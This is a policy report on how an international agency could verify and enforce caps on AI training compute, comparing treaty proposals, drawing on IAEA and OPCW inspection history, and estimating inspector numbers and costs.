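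A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the council could investigate. If it found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what Scher and colleagues call "Protective Actions".

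These actions include hacking a data centre to sabotage it, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing the site. Any member could take them against another member or a non-member if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that spelling out the conditions makes deterrence clearer and abuse less likely.

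The council would review each action afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, it apparently could not condemn a strike by the United States or China without that country's vote. The penalties would therefore threaten smaller countries much more than the two founders, which would mainly have to fear each other.

To leave, members would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable their large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This is stricter than the withdrawal clause of any arms-control treaty that Scher and colleagues found. They admit that a government determined to leave might ignore it, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but do not include them in the draft.

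In both texts, the agency would write the detailed technical rules, keep the chip register, gather evidence and test models. It would also control chip transfers and could halt training runs. Member states would find the chips in their territory, pass and enforce the criminal laws, and supply the intelligence. Their representatives on the council would judge violations, and governments would impose any sanctions and carry out any attacks.

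### An agency that supervises national regulators

The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes would leave much more to national governments. Each country's own regulator would require a risk assessment before a very large training run and might eventually have to approve such runs in advance. It would audit data centres, halt runs that broke the rules and punish the companies responsible. It could also decide whether a developer may release a finished model.

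Belfield describes one way to audit a data centre without learning what its chips are computing. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

The international agency would set common standards and monitor whether national regimes met them. It would later try out its own audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield would also have it promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. If it copied the IAEA's voting rules, a board of 35 countries would decide most questions by simple majority.

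This agency's main sanction would apply to states rather than developers, which it could not fine. A country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. That threat would matter to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which buy their chips abroad. It would matter less to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its effect on China would shrink as Chinese factories improved.

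### Who enforces Plan A?

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a scenario called Plan A, which is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies have to make all their AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, national governments enforce the deal. Openness about research "allows the nations of the world to understand what's happening and enforce guardrails". Governments can also see how companies use their compute, and regulators in each country control the companies there. A Consortium of nations steers AI development and at one point pauses it, but it is closer to a standing negotiation than to an agency with its own voting rules.

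One episode shows how it would settle a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the technology is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and they bargain, make threats and yell at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban that binds both countries, and the regulators work out the details. If such talks failed completely, each country could destroy the other's AI chips, provided it was willing to lose its own. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

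The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement. Treaties are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight over and give them a procedure for settling it, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Plan A has detailed arrangements for monitoring and destroying compute, but it gives the parties very few options between arguing and destroying both countries' most valuable investments. The essay argues that this gap exists because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable in Beijing. One of the plan's developers replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better institution if someone designed one, and still thought that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present race. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but in making it the developer concedes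 that Plan A leaves open how to settle disputes, which an international agency would have to decide.

### Less complete proposals

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI. None of these tasks involves entering a data centre or punishing anyone, so governments would keep all enforcement powers. The idea is easy to try and would give American and Chinese officials a place to talk. But an American-led body would struggle to persuade Beijing that it was neutral, and it is unclear what China would get in return for accepting a junior position.

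*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a "pause button" built from several tools, including chips with a tamper-proof cap on the operations they can perform and chips that need a licence to keep working. Export controls, production caps and the tracking of chips and users would support these tools. They could save an agency many inspections, because a chip without a valid licence would stop by itself. But if one government issued the licences, it could shut down other countries' data centres, so members would probably insist on sharing that power. Scher and colleagues mention, as an option, a system in which several countries would have to approve each chip's continued operation.

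In an earlier legal argument that starts from export controls, Zhang calls for a United Nations agency that would absorb the Wassenaar Arrangement. This could bring in China, which is not a Wassenaar member, and might replace 42 separate licensing policies with common decisions. But moving to the United Nations would not by itself end members' vetoes over the control lists or their freedom to license as they please. The new agency's charter would have to remove those powers, which governments have guarded since 1996. Like BIS and MOFCOM, an agency confined to exports would also have no authority over domestic training.

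| Proposal | Members | Voting rule | Inspection powers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | US and China at first; others can join | Consensus of the council | Constant monitoring of declared sites; challenge inspections if the US and China agree | Surrender of chips, calls for sanctions; members may sabotage or attack sites |
| ISIA (*Article III*) | All states that join; 15 on the council | Majority; two thirds to appoint or dismiss the director-general | Monitoring of training runs; challenge inspections by majority | Council reports violations to the conference; the agency can pause training |
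| International AI Agency (Belfield) | States with their own AI regulators | IAEA as the general model | Monitoring of national regimes; later, trial inspections of data centres | Loss of advanced chip imports |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | US, China and other countries | Bargaining between governments | Governments see all research and compute use | Bans by national regulators; destruction of each other's chips |
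| OpenAI's body (The Express Tribune) | Leading governments under the US, including China | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Would the great powers accept it?

The main objection to all the stronger designs is that the United States and China would never let foreign inspectors into their most valuable facilities or submit to a body that could outvote them. Recent events support this objection. On 2 October 2026, about a week after Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation. An administration that hesitates over a joint safety programme is unlikely to let Chinese officials approve training runs in Texas.

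Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They think it would appear if leaders understood the danger, since no government would knowingly accept even a 10% chance of human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that many policies look politically impossible "right up until" they become possible, and that a near miss or public pressure could change minds. The agreement could also start with much smaller steps. Some past treaties came about in these ways, but they don't show when governments would agree to this one, and Scher and colleagues warn that verification gets harder the longer governments wait.

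The MIRI agreement addresses the fear of losing control by giving both the United States and China a veto. To protect secrets, it would ban inspectors from removing data or storage devices, let governments reject individual inspectors, and reduce foreign access to military sites. These concessions would make the agreement easier to sign but reduce what inspectors could discover. Officials in either country might question the value of a right to inspect if the other country can refuse the inspection.

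*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other if a pact has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has several Chinese co-authors, explores what the two countries could check and where the limits lie. Better verification would address the worry about secret cheating, but it wouldn't win over a government that understood the terms and disliked them.

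In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that under Plan A the American and Chinese governments would still have to agree on who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to research and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive in Beijing and hard to accept in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This may be a harder problem than inspection, because monitoring technology cannot resolve a dispute over which country leads.

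One of Plan A's developers gave a partial answer in the discussion below the critical essay, arguing that the country that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States might become the more eager side if China caught up. The critic had pointed out that China leads in electricity, batteries and robots and may not expect to lose. If a deal depends on both governments being worried at the same time, there may be little time to make one. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's developers put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%.

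Under mutual vulnerability, a government could also use its power over the other's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if its own economy depended less on chips. The critic also notes that nuclear deterrence benefits from radar, which lets each side detect incoming missiles. Nobody has an equivalent for dangerous AI, so leaders would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A government that expected false alarms might refuse to put its economy at risk.

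Companies and citizens could also object to the inspectors. According to the same essay, Plan A would let governments read most of what passes through AI systems. Guaranteed privacy, in which providers store no conversations, would cover computing power equal to only 100,000 H100s worldwide. A weaker form would cover another 100 million, and up to 100 billion, about 99.9% of permitted compute, would have neither. The developer replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that other futures would bring worse surveillance. If the plan would still work, the privacy limits are negotiable, unlike the inspections.

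Great powers have occasionally joined bodies whose decisions they could not veto. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 41-member executive council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection on American soil that might threaten national security. Congress would probably demand at least the same power for the president before it let the ISIA into an American data centre.

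## How well have international inspectorates caught and stopped violations?

Most designs for an international compute agency borrow from the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their stocks and make no more. Both agencies are good at checking governments' declarations but much worse at finding hidden activity. When they find a violation, they depend on other governments to stop it.

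### How nuclear safeguards work

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons runs a plant that makes reactor fuel. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material on its territory. The government declares how much material there is and where. The plant's operator divides the site into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. Inspectors check these records against the material by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. They also leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves something between visits.

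Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that bombs use) in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a bomb-maker could manage with much less. The inspectors come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon. They measure many containers quickly and roughly to find large amounts missing from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to find small amounts missing from many. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detection. If the figures don't add up, they ask for an explanation and measure again, and the agency can request a special inspection that goes beyond its usual access.

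Until the 1990s the IAEA used its inspection system almost entirely at declared sites. The governments that designed the system around 1970 assumed that intelligence agencies would spot any secret plant, and that few countries could build one. They also thought states would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to approve the Additional Protocol in 1997, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must also declare related sites, such as uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can ask to take samples anywhere in the country, although a government that can't arrange access may offer an alternative. The agency now also plans its work country by country. The IAEA's *Strengthening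 the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how its analysts estimate the time a state would need to obtain bomb material by each possible route, and concentrate inspections on the quickest ones.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. Around 1982, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, partly in buildings next to those IAEA inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors found nothing wrong in the buildings they were shown. The programme came to light only after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

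After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had unusual success in stopping Iraq's nuclear programme. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and sent the IAEA and a special UN commission to find and destroy what was left. By the late 1990s they had dismantled the nuclear programme, but they worked in a defeated country under sanctions and the threat of further bombing. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own investigators later reached the same conclusion as the IAEA.

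The IAEA was much quicker in North Korea, whose safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The United States supplied satellite images of two suspected waste sites, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

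The United States then negotiated a deal that froze plutonium production for eight years. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. By then, governments had known about the violation for more than 13 years, so earlier detection would hardly have helped.

### Iran

Iran worked on uranium enrichment in secret from the mid-1980s. The IAEA did not notice until August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed a plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors then documented the programme in detail, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from December 2006. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.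 Iran later enriched uranium to close to weapons grade, and from 2021 it restricted inspectors' access.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

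The agency had also lost track of Iran's most dangerous uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the stockpile as 440.9 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it since before the bombing. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities in the autumn of 2025 (IAEA, 2025). But by June 2026, Iran was admitting them only to the Bushehr power plant.

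The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June an interim accord opened 60 days of talks, but the two sides disagreed about what they had signed. Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance announced the inspectors' return while Iranian officials denied agreeing to it. Kelly (2026) reports in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Grossi said the accord did require access. He wanted to check first whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

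In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but as a result the inspectors lost track of most of what survived. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters that Iran might have moved centrifuges to a secret site. The same problem could arise under the MIRI agreement, which would let members bomb a data centre as a last resort. The country under attack would probably expel the inspectors, and nobody would then know how many chips it had left.

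### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, three weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It joined under pressure from Russia and from the United States, which was threatening airstrikes. Ships carried Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants.

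The inspectors suspected from 2014 that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records 26 issues raised since then, of which Syria had resolved only seven by May 2026. Meanwhile, Bashar al-Assad's government used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, and the United States responded with airstrikes both times.

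Russia protected Assad in the Security Council. In 2017 it vetoed sanctions and later blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The OPCW's members, who can outvote Russia, gave the organisation its own power to identify attackers in 2018 and suspended some of Syria's rights as a member in 2021, but they could not make Assad reveal his weapons.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in Ghouta. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the new government had supported 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. By September Syria had destroyed 42 bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).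 The inspectors had suspected in less than a year that Assad was hiding weapons, but they took 12 years to find them and succeeded only because he had lost power.

Inspectors may still never find all of Syria's chemical weapons. The OPCW has information on more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 that Syria declared, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one location before inspectors could secure them. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a fully accurate declaration is possible.

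### Finding a violation and stopping it

The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, and the OPCW can suspend a member's rights, but neither can impose sanctions or use force. In Iraq and Syria, powerful states were willing to fight or credibly threatened to, and the inspectors could then remove weapons. In North Korea, the inspectors had good evidence early, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of acting on it.

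The inspectors' findings can still make action more likely. Baker suggests that governments may doubt an accusation from a foreign intelligence agency, which has its own interests and won't reveal its methods, and that an IAEA investigation can give the accusation international credibility. This would be useful for compute controls, because Beijing and Washington would each dismiss the other's accusation of a secret training run.

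However, Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria were all much weaker than the states pressing them. Under a compute cap, the most serious violator could be the United States or China, each of which can veto any Security Council resolution. The closest precedent is Russia, which also has a veto. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility, and no inspector went to Russia to look for the source. Britain could have requested a challenge inspection, but neither it nor any other member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

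A majority on the proposed ISIA's council could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre, but the host government could still refuse to let inspectors in. The strongest penalty would then be for the other country to stop observing the cap. That threat might deter two closely matched rivals from cheating, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

### The members that follow the rules

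These four cases are exceptions among nearly 200 states. In 2025 the IAEA carried out almost 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea left the treaty before it acquired them.

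The OPCW has a similar record with declared chemical weapons. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States, so great powers do accept foreign inspectors at sensitive military sites once they have decided to give something up.

For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. For another 61 states that had also accepted the Additional Protocol, it could conclude this only for declared material. Many of these 61 states are probably doing nothing wrong, but the agency needs years of evidence before it will rule out a secret programme.

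The good record also comes partly from countries that never wanted a bomb. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty, and safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed most of those programmes. Inspectors have had few chances to demonstrate the protocol's wider powers. A compute cap would be a harder test from the start, because nearly every leading developer wants to train larger models.

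### Are chips like uranium?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She gives voluntary reporting by developers, for example on their computing use, a medium rating. She gives an itemised list of the hardware in each data centre a low rating, because no existing international body could demand it.

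Krawec's ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how much cheating it would catch. The database would miss hidden training runs, the cases that matter most, unless somebody leaked them. The hardware list corresponds to the core of nuclear safeguards, and its low rating reflects technical difficulty less than missing legal powers, which governments could create by treaty. More generally, Krawec advises comparing several kinds of evidence, as the IAEA does with state reports, its own inspections and outside information. This would work for chips too, since a cheating company would have to falsify its inventory, sales records and electricity bills consistently.

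Uranium and plutonium emit radiation and leave particles behind. After tips from other governments, IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. Chips leave no such trace, so if a company moves its servers out of a warehouse, an inspector who arrives a week later may find cable trays and cooling pipes but nothing to show what the machines computed.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because each chip is a single object that can carry a serial number, while nuclear material often moves through a plant as liquid, powder or gas. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, through measurement error alone.

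Inspectors can check a random sample of the millions of AI chips. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, an inspector who checks n of them has a (1 − f)^n chance of finding none missing. Suppose a country declares a million B200s and has secretly removed 14,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in three months. Checking about 210 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But under the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^24 operations, a violation would take only 140 chips, and the inspector would have to check more than 21,000 for the same chance of detection. A strict cap therefore requires much more careful accounting. Sampling also can't find chips that nobody declared.

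The best protection against undeclared chips is to count chips as they leave the few factories that make them. Uranium is harder to track from the start because many countries mine it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this advantage is shrinking as chipmaking spreads. The count would also miss chips sold before it began, much as North Korea's first declaration did not include the plutonium it had separated before 1992.

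A large data centre is easier to find than a small enrichment plant because it gives off heat and draws a lot of power. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection, but it can't alone distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. No published study gives its false alarm rate.

Small training runs could escape notice altogether. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of only 150 kilowatts, which was unlikely to reveal the run. Training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate, so the MIRI agreement would have required its developers to get permission.

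Plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades, while a chip becomes outdated within a few years. Hidden chips therefore soon matter less in a race to build the best model, but they may still become more dangerous in absolute terms, because better training methods get more out of the same hardware.

The IAEA classes a route to bomb material as short if it takes two years or less. If an AI training run takes three months, a 17-month gap in inspections like the one in Iran would leave time for five. Monthly visits might catch a run in progress, but annual visits, like those for some nuclear material, would usually come too late. A compute agency would therefore need permanent staff or continuous monitoring at the largest sites.

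The biggest difference between nuclear and compute inspection is that nuclear inspectors mainly have to show that material is still where it should be, while a compute inspector may find every chip in its rack and still not know whether the owner is breaking the cap. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to fool it. Meters built into chips would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

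Meters may not need to be perfectly secure, though. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals, which anyone can break but inspectors will notice. This works if someone checks the seal soon afterwards and breaking it has consequences.

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. That seems right for counting chips in known data centres, but optimistic for checking what they compute, because the methods are immature and the owner has more to lose. Stolen model weights can be used immediately, whereas an inspector who sees a centrifuge can't carry the plant away. The IAEA has protected secrets well, with no proven leak between 1970 and 1998, according to an agency history that Baker cites. But American officials acknowledged in 1999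 that US spies had worked under cover of the separate UN commission in Iraq, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to raise this.

The history of nuclear safeguards also offers some lessons on how to begin. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and Baker reports that the nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for safeguards. The United States and China could open some of their commercial data centres to inspectors before asking other countries to do so. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments accepted more intrusive checks as they gained experience.

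Starting with limited powers worked for nuclear inspections, but adding powers later was slow. The IAEA's board could approve new techniques such as environmental sampling fairly quickly, but the wider access in the Additional Protocol needed each state's consent. By mid-2025, 28 years after the board approved the protocol, 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force. A compute agreement would do better to include the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, even if inspectors rarely used it at first.

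## What would each option cost, how many people would it need, and how long would it take?

An agency that visited each of the world's 500 or so largest data centres every month would need at least 500 inspectors and cost roughly $250 million to $375 million a year. BIS has asked for more than that for 2027. The sum is also small compared with what AI developers spend, since the 14,000 chips that could perform 10^26 operations in three months cost about $700 million. Hiring people who understand AI and getting governments to agree would be harder than finding the money. Past negotiated inspection systems took two to 17 years to go from first talks to first inspection.

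### What the existing agencies spend

Congress gave the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $235 million for the 2026 financial year, which ended in September. BIS had asked for $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For 2027 it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

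Most of the new money would go to enforcement. Kessler (2026), who heads the agency, asked Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* to raise the enforcement unit's funding from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669 and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. He said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger". A tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 positions, so the request is well below what he said the unit should have.

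Only part of this money pays for controlling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also runs the investigations behind American tariffs on steel and cars, and enforces a ban on Chinese software in new vehicles. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 includes criminal convictions for sending guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

China's Ministry of Commerce does not appear to publish a separate budget or staff count for export control. Figures for the ministry alone would understate the total, because provincial officials and customs officers do much of the work.

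The nuclear and chemical inspectorates are easier to compare. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office, puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2015 at $375.8 million, of which $144.2 million (38%) was for safeguards. By the mid-2020s the regular budget had passed €400 million, with a similar share for safeguards.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Work in the field |
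|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, 2026 | $235 million, of which $122 million for enforcement | 299 enforcement positions | 25 enforcement officials overseas |
| BIS, 2027 request | $450 million, of which $301 million for enforcement | 1,077 positions, 669 of them in enforcement | 65 enforcement officials overseas |
| MOFCOM, export control | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| IAEA, mid-2020s | Over €400 million, nearly two fifths for safeguards | About 2,500, including 250 to 300 inspectors | About 14,000 inspector-days a year |
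| OPCW, mid-2020s | About €80 million | About 500 | About 240 industry inspections in a normal year |

### How much work BIS gets through

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 days in 2024, according to its annual report. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, put the 2023 average at 38 days and blamed the Trump administration for the slowdown, but most of it happened before Trump took office.

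The average may also leave out the longest waits, because an application doesn't count towards it until BIS decides on it. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some companies have waited one to two years. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of the exporters surveyed reported average waits of more than 180 days, but only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) put the average for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan at 76 days in the first half of 2025.

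Exporters and their customers bear the cost of these delays. If the servers in the $50 million order to Malaysia lose their value evenly over five years, a 62-day wait costs about $1.7 million.

Congress has given BIS few extra licensing staff. GAO's *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025) found that BIS had 217 positions for licensing and rule-writing in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and most of the agency's other growth was in a new office for the security of communications technology. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, so neither Congress nor the agency could reliably estimate how many people chip controls require.

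BIS's officers abroad are busier still. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, and officers posted overseas carried out about 88% of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of these officers at 12 in June 2025. That is about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. Kessler's figure of 25 officials may include other staff, but if all of them did checks, the average would be 65. An officer with 135 checks a year can confirm that a server is in its rack but has little time to study how a data centre uses its machines.

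### How many inspectors would a compute agency need?

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

inspectors = sites × visits a year × person-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

Scher and Thiergart count 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspecting each one monthly would match the IAEA's schedule for the most sensitive nuclear material. Each visit is assumed to take ten person-days, about what New START allowed, with teams of up to ten people spending roughly a day at a base. If each inspector spends 120 days a year in the field and the rest on travel, training and reports, the agency needs 500 sites × 12 visits × 10 person-days ÷ 120 days = 500 inspectors.

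The assumed number of field days per inspector may be too high. The IAEA's 14,000 inspector-days, divided among 250 to 300 inspectors, come to about 50 each. Some of these inspectors spend most of their time analysing information in Vienna, which a compute agency could leave to other staff. But if its inspectors also averaged about 50 field days, it would need 1,200 of them.

| Assumptions | Sites | Visits a year | Person-days per visit | Field days per inspector | Inspectors |
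|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | 500 | 12 | 10 | 120 | 500 |
| Monthly visits, IAEA's average field time | 500 | 12 | 10 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Quarterly visits | 500 | 4 | 10 | 120 | 167 |
| Quarterly visits with hardware monitoring | 500 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 67 |
| Hardware monitoring extended to smaller sites | 5,000 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 667 |

Monthly visits to 500 sites would mean 6,000 inspections a year, twice as many as the IAEA carries out worldwide. Under New START, the United States and Russia relied on 36 a year between them, which would need about three inspectors by the same formula. A bilateral compute agreement with a fixed number of short-notice visits would therefore cost very little to run, but each data centre would have only a small chance of a visit in any given month.

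Counting chips would take little of the inspectors' time. The MIRI agreement's ceiling would require a large sample, about 21,000 chips, but at five minutes a chip (a guess) the count would take only 1,750 hours, or about 220 person-days. Repeating it every month would occupy 22 inspectors, and the others would be needed to find out what the chips were being used for.

Stationing permanent inspectors at the largest sites would require more staff. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, once shifts, weekends and holidays are included, so covering 50 sites would take 250 people. If the American and Chinese governments didn't trust each other's inspectors and each kept its own at every site, the total would be 500.

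Hardware monitoring could greatly reduce these numbers. If meters in the chips recorded their use, inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody had tampered with the meters, and four people might manage a site in a day. With the quarterly visits assumed in the table, the total would fall to 67. The agency would still need engineers to design and test the meters, and analysts to read the data. It couldn't start this way, because nobody has developed the meters yet. On the timetable Ansari cites, an agency founded in 2027 would need a large visiting staff until at least the early 2030s, after which it could move people to smaller sites.

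Some checks need computers as well as people. To repeat 1% of a 10^26-operation training run, inspectors would need 10^24 operations. A thousand B200 chips, costing about $50 million, could do this in about 13 days at 40% utilisation. The agency could check more than 20 such runs a year if developers trusted its computers with their models.

### Does the Iran deal support these estimates?

The IAEA's cost estimate for verifying the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful check, because it covered a large amount of new inspection work in a single country. GAO reported that the IAEA expected to need about $10 million a year for 15 years on top of its existing safeguards budget. The IAEA also planned to move 18 experienced inspectors to a new Iran task force, and to hire and train others.

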